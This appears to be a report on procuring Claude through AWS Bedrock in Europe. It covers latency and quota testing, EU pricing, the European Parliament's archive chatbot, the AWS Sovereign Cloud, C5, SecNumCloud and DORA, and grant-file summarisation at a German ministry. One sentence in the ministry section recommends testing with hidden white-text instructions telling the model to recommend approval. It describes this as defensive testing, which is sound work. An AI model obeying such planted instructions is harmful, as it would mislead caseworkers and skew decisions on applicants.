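Speeds in tokens can also mislead a company comparing old and new models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts Opus 4.6 at 42 to 45 tokens a second, well below Opus 5. But according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, models from Claude 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens. After adjusting for that, the two models write roughly the same number of words a second.

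### Quotas and busy periods

A Bedrock request can fail because the customer has used up its quota or because AWS has run out of free machines. Bedrock normally returns a throttling error (code 429) in the first case and a "service unavailable" error (code 503) in the second. A higher quota fixes only the first problem.

Bedrock limits both requests and tokens per minute, with separate quotas for Geo and Global inference. A company should check its new limits before moving from Global to the EU profile, since AWS advertises higher quotas as an advantage of Global inference. Customers can see their quotas and request increases in the Service Quotas console.

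Requests to some older models use up the token quota faster than their token counts suggest. For Sonnet 4.5, AWS counts each output token as five toward the quota, but bills it as one. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore uses 15,000 tokens of quota on Sonnet 4.5 but 11,000 on Opus 5.

Even a customer well within its quota may have to wait if the machines are busy. A small group of machines nearby can therefore be slower than a large group far away. Suppose each request occupies one slot on a machine for eight seconds, requests arrive at random, and 90% of the slots are in use on average. The standard Erlang C queueing formula gives an average wait of about 5.3 seconds with 10 slots and 0.2 seconds with 100.

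The larger pool is just as busy, but a slot becomes free ten times as often. A request sent to Virginia spends 0.09 seconds travelling but waits about five seconds less in the queue. These numbers are invented, and real servers handle requests in more complicated ways. Nobody outside AWS can calculate the real wait without knowing how many machines serve the EU profile.

Time zones make a worldwide pool even more useful. When offices in Munich are busy at 10 a.m., it is 4 a.m. in Ohio. The advantage shrinks by 3 p.m. in Munich, when Americans are starting work too.

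AWS's guide for European customers also describes Global profiles as more resilient to shortages at peak hours. Google's customers face the same choice between distance and capacity. Li, a Google engineer, recommends a single-region endpoint for low latency and an EU-wide one for reliability. According to Anthropic, however, Google offers single-region endpoints for Claude only up to Sonnet 4.6, so users of newer models have to choose between the EU-wide and global endpoints.

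Published failure rates are of limited help, so a company needs to measure its own. One late-October snapshot from Artificial Analysis appears to show that 2.6% of Opus 5 requests failed on Bedrock and none at Anthropic. Another from about the same time shows no failures at either. Failures may come in short bursts that an average hides, and neither snapshot covers Europe separately.

### A test that a customer can run

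The test should use the customer's own prompts and run for at least a working week.

1. Run the test program in the AWS Region where the real software will run.
2. Choose a few typical prompts, such as a short question and a long document, and limit the length of the answers. Turn reasoning off or keep the effort setting the same throughout.
3. Take turns between In-Region, EU Geo and Global inference, so that each option gets the same share of busy and quiet periods.
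4. Send about 20 requests per option every hour from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., which gives 1,000 per option over five days.
5. Record the time to the first token, the total time, the number of output tokens and any error. Take the place where each request ran from the `inferenceRegion` field in CloudTrail.
6. For each option and hour, work out the median and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish.

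The 95th percentile matters because users remember slow answers, but estimating it reliably takes many more requests than estimating the median. Another weakness of the Frankfurt test is that it used only 30 requests, so its 95th percentile depends on the slowest one or two.

AWS's software libraries usually retry failed requests automatically. The tester should turn this off or log every attempt, because otherwise a throttled request looks like a slow one.

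Only some Regions allow a fair comparison of all three options. London does for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, because all three are available there through the same endpoint. In Ireland and Stockholm, In-Region inference for Opus 5 uses a different endpoint from the other two options, so a measured difference could come from the endpoint rather than from distance. A company in Frankfurt or Paris can compare only EU Geo and Global.

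| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Global starts 0.1 to 0.2 seconds later at every hour | Distance |
| EU Geo slows down at busy hours but Global doesn't | Too few free machines in the EU |
| Both slow down in the afternoon | High demand worldwide |
| Both start equally fast, but one finishes later | Longer answers or slower machines |
| Throttling errors appear as the company sends more | The company's own quota |

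The full test of 3,000 requests costs about $45 on Opus 5.5, with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens per request. That is little compared with the cost of using the wrong option for a year. A company that depends on Claude should repeat the test every few months because AWS may add machines or customers at any time.

### What European processing costs

On Bedrock, regional inference costs 10% more than global inference. According to Anthropic, this surcharge applies to Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and all later models. AWS describes the same gap as a saving of about 10% for customers who choose Global. LLMReference's *Claude Opus 5 on AWS Bedrock*, a price-comparison page, lists the model at $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 from Anthropic.

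The surcharge applies to both In-Region and EU Geo inference, so a company pays no more to keep requests in one Region than to let them run across the EU. AWS bases the price on the source Region and doesn't charge for routing. If Bedrock passes a Frankfurt request to Stockholm, the customer pays the Frankfurt price.

Suppose a company sends 1 billion input tokens and receives 200 million output tokens. The table adds the 10% surcharge to Anthropic's late-November list prices.

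| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Global | EU or single Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8,000 | $8,800 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $4,000 | $4,400 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 | $220 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16,000 | No EU option confirmed |

AWS sets its own prices for Bedrock, so buyers should check them before signing. The choice of model affects cost more than the EU surcharge does. Opus 5.5 costs less in the EU than the older Opus 5 does anywhere.

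A company moving from Opus 4.6 should compare the cost of the same text on each model, because the newer models split it into more tokens. Opus 5 has the same price per token as Opus 4.6 but costs about 30% more for the same document. Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper per token than either, which almost cancels out the increase.

The surcharge is also modest for Bedrock. AWS's August price page, *Amazon Bedrock*, listed Devstral 2, a programming model from France's Mistral, at prices 20% higher in Frankfurt and 55% higher in London than in Virginia.

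#### Anthropic's charge for US-only inference

Anthropic charges 1.1 times the normal price when a customer sets `inference_geo` to "us". The higher price applies to input, output and cached text on Claude 4.6 and later models, on every service that uses this setting. Microsoft Foundry applies the same multiplier for its US data zone.

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Opus 4.6 at $5.50 and $27.50 with this setting, the same as Bedrock's regional price for Opus 5. But the setting keeps requests in the United States, while most European customers want them to stay in Europe.

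#### Paying less or getting faster answers

Two discounts can outweigh the European surcharge. One is for batch inference, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. AWS charges half price for this on selected models, and the Opus 5 card lists batch inference as supported. An insurer that wants summaries of 50,000 old letters could use it because it doesn't need them within seconds, but it should confirm that its chosen profile accepts batches.

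Prompt caching helps companies that send the same text repeatedly. If the insurer attaches a 50,000-token policy manual to every letter, then at Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5 the manual costs $0.20 per request without caching. With caching, it costs $0.25 in the first request and $0.01 in each later one that arrives before the stored copy expires. Bedrock lets Opus 5 customers keep the copy for five minutes or an hour.

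Faster output is harder to buy in Europe. AWS's Priority tier improves output speed by up to 25% on most models that support it, but Opus 5 doesn't support it. Anthropic's fast mode generates output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which could cut the 500-token answer from 8.3 seconds to 3.3. Anthropic doesn't list fast mode for Bedrock, and none of the services that offer it for Opus 5.5 lets customers confine requests to Europe. For a company whose data may leave Europe, fast mode could save about 50 times as much time as avoiding the Atlantic crossing would.

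Negotiated discounts can change the comparison again. A company with a private price agreement for Bedrock should speak to AWS or Anthropic before it starts using Claude Platform on AWS, because Anthropic can't apply a discount to usage from before the customer accepts the new offer. The finance team should look for Claude charges under the model provider's name rather than under Bedrock, because AWS sells Opus 5 through its Marketplace.

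## Buying Claude for a public body or regulated company

The European Parliament uses Claude to answer questions about its historical archives, which are already open to the public, so this is a weak precedent for a ministry that wants to use Claude on confidential files. The purchase still drew criticism over testing, risk assessment and control that other public buyers can learn from.

### The European Parliament's archive

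In October 2024 the European Parliament launched "Ask the EP Archives", also known as Archibot. Anyone can type a question on the Parliament's website and get an answer drawn from old resolutions, reports and proceedings. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* says that the tool covers 2.1 million documents and cuts search and analysis time by 80%. The Parliament also puts the count at more than 2 million. Anthropic doesn't explain how the time saving was measured.

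Claude doesn't read the whole archive for each question. Delépine (2025), in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, describes how the system finds the relevant passages first:

1. Software divides each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens and converts each passage into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning.
2. When someone asks a question, a keyword search picks the 10 best results and a search by meaning picks another 20.
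3. A ranking step reorders these 30 and keeps eight at most.
4. Claude writes an answer from those passages, in any of the EU's 24 official languages.

The passages make invented answers less likely, but the search can miss the right document, and Claude can misread the ones it gets. Delépine, who works in the Parliament's archives, is too optimistic in writing that this approach avoids the problem.

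C2DH's *Revolutionizing Historical Research*, a notice for a talk at the University of Luxembourg, describes the data as public archives from 1952 to 1994. The data is mostly harmless, but old documents can still contain personal data, and so can users' questions.

The European Parliament's Archibot uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but neither the Parliament nor Anthropic has publicly named the AWS Region or the inference option. Archibot therefore isn't evidence that an EU institution has confined Claude to Europe, although Anthropic lists Archibot on its page about regional compliance.

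#### What the critics found

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained internal documents about the project. Its *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) reports that the Parliament tested the system with 30 questions in French, considered no alternative to language models, and carried out no data protection impact assessment. The archivists had designed the system for researchers and historians but opened it to everyone.

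As its main example of an error, ICCL says Claude got the first president of the European Commission wrong, but the answer it quotes names "Robert Schuman 7" as the first president of the European Parliament. Schuman did lead the Parliament's predecessor from 1958, so the answer may have been closer to the truth than ICCL suggests. The models were also much older than today's. The criticism of the test itself is stronger, because 30 questions in one language can't show how a system performs in 24 languages.

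ICCL also found that, to safeguard human rights and personal data, the Parliament had relied on Anthropic's description of how it trains Claude. A buyer still needs to make its own assessment, however the supplier trains its model.

Finally, ICCL objected that there was no tender and no contract with Anthropic. The Parliament bought Bedrock through the Commission's contract with AWS. The lack of a contract with Anthropic is less of a concern because AWS is the data processor on Bedrock. But an institution that buys through another body's contract still needs to know that contract's terms on data location, retention and exit.

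The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, doesn't appear to have published a finding on Archibot. Its own staff use GPT@EC, the Commission's AI assistant, and an EDPS notice (2026) lists two American cloud providers, AWS and Microsoft Azure, among the processors for that use.

The Parliament is more careful with its internal work. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reports that the Parliament disabled AI features on work devices because of concern about what happens to data in the cloud. According to TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*, it has also been preparing an approved platform for members and staff, whose models include Claude Sonnet. The Parliament has thus sensibly opened Claude to the public for old records while restricting AI tools for current ones.

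### Norges Bank Investment Management and Novo Nordisk

Anthropic also names two large Nordic organisations as customers, including Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic says the organisation "handles $1.7T in assets with European data protection compliance". That figure is the size of the fund and doesn't measure how much work Claude does.

*Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) reports that the fund's chief executive set a target of raising productivity by 20% with AI. This figure is a goal for all the fund's AI tools combined, not a measured result.

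Anthropic also says that Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, cut the time it spends on regulatory documents by 90%, but doesn't give the starting point or say which documents the figure covers. Nor does it say which cloud or Region either customer uses, so a buyer who wants to copy their arrangements should ask the customers.

### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

AWS opened a separate cloud for European customers in January 2026. Its only Region so far, `eusc-de-east-1`, is in Brandenburg. The Frankfurt Region, `eu-central-1`, belongs to the ordinary AWS cloud, so a contract that specifies only "AWS in Germany" could refer to either Region.

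| | Ordinary EU Region, such as Frankfurt | European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | AWS's worldwide organisation | EU residents only |
| Accounts and permissions | Shared with AWS's other commercial Regions | Separate system in the EU |
| Billing and usage records | AWS's ordinary systems | Separate systems in the EU |
| Legal entity | Usually AWS's Luxembourg company | German companies under a new European parent |
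| Ultimate owner | Amazon, in the United States | Amazon, in the United States |
| Current Claude models | Yes | None listed |

Amazon says the Sovereign Cloud could keep running indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the world. In an emergency, authorised staff in the EU would have access to a copy of the source code. EU citizens manage the German companies. Amazon employees hold three of the five seats on the advisory board that oversees sovereignty matters, and independent members hold the other two.

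Wittig (2026), in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, gives a more independent account, though his company sells software for AWS. He moved a product to the sovereign cloud in early 2026 and praised its technical separation. He also found missing services, slower support and only two availability zones (groups of data centres that can back each other up) instead of the three he had expected. AWS has since added some of the missing services. Wittig notes that critics question the German companies' legal independence because they remain subsidiaries of an American company.

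#### Whether it offers Claude

The latest available list did not include Claude in the Sovereign Cloud. The Sovereign Cloud's documentation is easy to misread because its website also describes ordinary AWS Regions. For example, one page introduces Claude Opus 5.5 but warns that services may differ in the Sovereign Cloud. The Sovereign Cloud's guide to Bedrock has no list of models and refers readers to the general table of Regions.

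In the 1 November copy of that table, AWS lists `eusc-de-east-1` for two models, Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite, but not for any Claude model.

Fröhlich and Söldner reported in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, from an AWS conference in May, that Amazon would add Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI in the coming months. Claude wasn't among them. None of those models appeared for Brandenburg in the November table, so a buyer shouldn't plan around an announced model until AWS lists it there.

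### The rules a buyer meets

A public buyer may come across five sets of rules, and "European hosting" satisfies only some of them.

| Rule | Who has to deal with it | Position in December 2026 | Can Claude on Bedrock in an EU Region satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Sovereignty Framework | Bidders for Commission cloud contracts that use it | In use since October 2025 | Only if the tender accepts substantial non-EU control |
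| Cloud and AI Development Act | Nobody yet | Proposal | Too early to tell |
| SecNumCloud | French public bodies with particularly sensitive data, and their suppliers | In force | No |
| C5 | Many German public bodies and healthcare organisations | In force | Yes, if AWS's audit report covers the exact service and Regions |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | In force since January 2025 | Yes, with the right contract and a workable exit plan |

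#### The Commission's framework and proposed law

The Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a €180 million cloud tender. The framework rates a service on eight points, including ownership, exposure to foreign law, supply chain and control of data and AI. Each point gets a level from 0, where non-EU parties have exclusive control, to 4, where the EU has complete control. A buyer can set a minimum level in a tender and also score bidders.

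Bedrock would probably do well on security but badly on ownership and foreign law, so whether it passes depends on the minimum the buyer sets. The framework doesn't bind ministries, but they can use its questions in their own tenders.

The Cloud and AI Development Act could matter more, because it would be law. In its 2025 plan for AI, the Commission said it wanted the act to help triple the EU's data-centre capacity and ensure that a narrow set of highly critical uses could run on secure clouds based in the EU. The Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the proposal. A buyer who signs a multi-year contract should reserve the right to leave if the final law rules out the service.

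#### SecNumCloud and C5

People often mention the French and German schemes together, but they test different things.

SecNumCloud is a qualification that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. To protect against foreign law, its current rules require the provider to have its headquarters in the EU and limit owners from outside the EU to 24% individually and 39% together. Amazon owns all of AWS, so neither Bedrock in Paris nor the Sovereign Cloud can meet the ownership limits.

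C5 is a list of security criteria from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. An independent auditor checks the provider against it and writes a report. The provider must disclose where it processes data and which countries' laws apply, but American ownership doesn't disqualify it. The customer then decides whether the disclosed risks are acceptable.

AWS publishes C5 reports for its customers. The buyer should check that the report covers Bedrock and all six Regions on the EU profile, since a request sent to Frankfurt may run in Milan. A type 2 report is stronger evidence than a type 1 because the auditor has tested whether the controls worked over a period of months. German law requires type 2 for cloud services that handle patients' data.

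Anthropic's compliance page lists several security certifications, such as ISO 27001, but not C5 or SecNumCloud. This omission matters little for buyers using Claude on Bedrock, which AWS runs, but would matter much more for a service that Anthropic operates itself.

#### DORA

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is an EU regulation intended to keep financial firms running when their technology suppliers fail. It requires a firm to know its suppliers, keep a register of contracts, test its systems and be able to leave a supplier. It doesn't require a European supplier or European hosting.

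The contract must name the countries or regions where the supplier will process and store data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. Bedrock's EU profile, with its fixed list of destinations, fits this requirement well, but Global inference does not.

In November 2025, European regulators put AWS on their first list of critical technology suppliers to the financial sector, which places it under direct EU supervision. Each bank is still responsible for its own use of AWS.

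AWS promotes the Sovereign Cloud as a way to meet DORA. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) makes that case, but it is a sponsored article by AWS's chief technologist for the product. AWS doesn't yet offer Claude on the Sovereign Cloud, so a bank that wants Claude can't use it there.

### A German state ministry

Suppose a state ministry of economic affairs handles 100,000 business grant applications each year. It wants Claude to summarise each file so caseworkers can find the important facts faster. Caseworkers will still read the key documents and make the decisions.

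#### Classify the files

The ministry should sort its files before it talks to a supplier, because the strictest category may need a different system.

| Type of file | Decision |
|---|---|
| Published decisions and guidance | Claude is acceptable on most routes |
| Ordinary grant applications, with names, addresses and company accounts | Claude is acceptable with EU processing and no retention |
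| Files with medical, social-benefit or tax data | Exclude them until a lawyer confirms that the secrecy rules allow an outside processor |
| Classified files, including the lowest level, VS-NfD | Exclude them unless the responsible security authority has approved the exact service |

A single grant file can belong to two categories. For example, if an applicant explains a missed deadline with a doctor's letter, the file also contains medical data. The ministry needs a way to catch such documents, and it is more likely to catch them if a caseworker uploads the file than if the file is transferred automatically overnight.

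The ministry should also carry out a data protection impact assessment at this stage, a step ICCL found missing at the Parliament. It should involve its staff council too, since logs of who requested which summary could be used to monitor employees.

#### Choose the route and model

For ordinary grant files, Bedrock's EU profile is a good choice, with Frankfurt as the source Region and retention set to `none`. The Google-managed service is a reasonable alternative if the state already uses Google Cloud and the model it needs has an EU endpoint. The other routes either can't be restricted to Europe or, like Copilot, don't suit software that processes case files automatically.

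Sonnet 5.5 is the model to test first. If an average file has 20,000 input tokens and the summary has 500, a year's work would cost about $5,000 with Sonnet 5.5 and about $9,900 with Opus 5.5, at Anthropic's list prices plus the 10% EU surcharge. Reasoning would add to both figures, but they are small compared with the cost of connecting Claude to the case-management system, so the ministry can afford to use Opus 5.5 if it makes fewer mistakes.

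To find out, the buyer could have caseworkers compare Claude's summaries of 200 closed files with the originals. They should count missing facts separately from invented ones, because a missing bankruptcy notice may do more harm than a wrong date and is harder to spot. The test should also include a European model. The Parliament compared Claude mainly with Amazon's Titan, so its test couldn't show whether it needed an American model.

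Some files should contain hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to recommend approval, because applicants write much of what Claude will read and some may try this.

#### Set the contract terms

A state ministry normally has to hold an EU-wide tender if the whole contract, including integration and support, is worth at least €216,000 before VAT. It can't split the purchase to stay below that amount. It could also buy through the state's IT provider or an existing framework agreement, as the Parliament did through the Commission.

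German public bodies usually buy cloud services on standard terms called EVB-IT Cloud. For Claude, the contract should also include:

- the six EU Regions as the only places for processing, and Frankfurt for any stored logs
- no retention of prompts and answers, and no use of them for training
- a list of subprocessors, and the ministry's approval for any support access from outside the EU
- notice of any foreign demand for the ministry's data, where the law allows it
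- a current type 2 C5 report each year
- the right to leave without a penalty if the service stops or the law changes

AWS won't rewrite its standard terms for a $5,000 customer. The state's IT provider has a better chance of getting changes because it buys for many ministries. If AWS refuses one of these terms, the ministry should record whether a technical control achieves the same result. For example, the access rule that blocks processing outside the EU protects the ministry more than a contract clause does.

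#### The finding that would end the purchase

The ministry should stop the purchase if its legal or security officers conclude that the files must be beyond the reach of any non-EU authority. No Claude route can meet that requirement, even with retention set to `none`, because each one depends on an American company.

The officers should answer this question in writing before the tender. If they leave it until the end, the ministry will have spent months on tests and negotiations, and there will be pressure to accept a weaker answer.

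Bedrock's Frankfurt region can't satisfy a rule that Claude must process the files in Germany, but AWS AI Factories might. EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) explains that the customer supplies the space and electricity while AWS supplies and runs the equipment. According to Сизов's *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (2026), new hardware isolates the work so that neither AWS nor Anthropic can see prompts, answers or uploaded files.

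That would be excessive for one ministry's summaries. A state that wanted it for many agencies would need to confirm which models are available and whether the system can run without a connection to an ordinary AWS Region.

### How a bank's decision differs

The Dublin bank that uses Opus 5 for loan files has the same questions about data but puts more effort into what happens when Claude fails. Under DORA, it must decide whether Claude supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance.

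Whether Claude supports a critical or important function at a bank depends on how the bank uses it, even when the model is the same. A tool that summarises old loan files for analysts probably doesn't support one. If the bank can't approve new loans without Claude's output, the tool probably does, and the bank then needs stronger audit rights, service targets and a tested exit plan.

| | State ministry | Bank |
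|---|---|---|
| First question | Does the law allow an outside company to process these files? | Is the function critical or important? |
| Main evidence from AWS | C5 report | DORA contract terms, audit reports and service records |
| American ownership | May rule out the purchase | A risk to assess and record |
| Finding that ends the purchase | The files must be beyond the reach of non-EU authorities | The bank can't leave or replace the service without serious disruption |

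The bank also has to consider how much it already depends on AWS. If its payment system and its fallback model both run there, an AWS failure could stop everything at once. A second model on Bedrock would help if Anthropic suspended Claude but not if Bedrock went down.

### Whether public bodies should buy from American providers at all

Opponents argue that a public body gives up control when it buys from an American supplier, even under a good contract. ICCL said of the archive, "The Parliament is not in control. Amazon is." The June suspension gave opponents a concrete example, because Washington cut off European users without consulting their governments. Public money spent on AWS also doesn't help European suppliers become good enough to replace it.

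Some governments have acted on this, including the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which has moved its administration's email from Microsoft to open-source software. Public bodies can make a similar choice for AI by using Mistral or hosting open-weight models themselves, though the most capable models are harder to replace than email.

Supporters answer that refusing American technology also has drawbacks. If a weaker model misses facts in case files, applicants wait longer or get worse decisions. Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, favours strengthening European suppliers while adapting foreign products for secure use, so she supports offerings like the Sovereign Cloud. Jarkko Levasma, who heads public-sector IT at Finland's finance ministry, called the Sovereign Cloud "an excellent addition". Both statements come from Amazon's launch announcement, which quoted no critics, but Plattner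 also said that her agency would monitor how AWS put its promises into practice.

Buyers seem to be moving towards the opponents' position. Mobile Europe cites a Gartner survey from November 2025 in which 61% of IT leaders in Western Europe expected geopolitics to increase their reliance on local or regional cloud providers. These are only intentions, and many of those organisations may still renew their American contracts. Wittig, who has a commercial interest in the Sovereign Cloud's success, also doubts that governments will embrace it in the current political climate.

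A complete ban would be hard to justify for tasks like the grant summaries. The files aren't secret, AWS needn't keep them, and caseworkers can go back to reading them unaided if Claude becomes unavailable. The opponents have the stronger case where a public body can't do its job without the service, or where foreign access to the data would be unacceptable even once. A ministry that buys Claude for tasks like the summaries should avoid becoming dependent on it. If the ministry cuts the caseworkers' jobs because Claude saves them time, it will have no one to read the files if the service stops.
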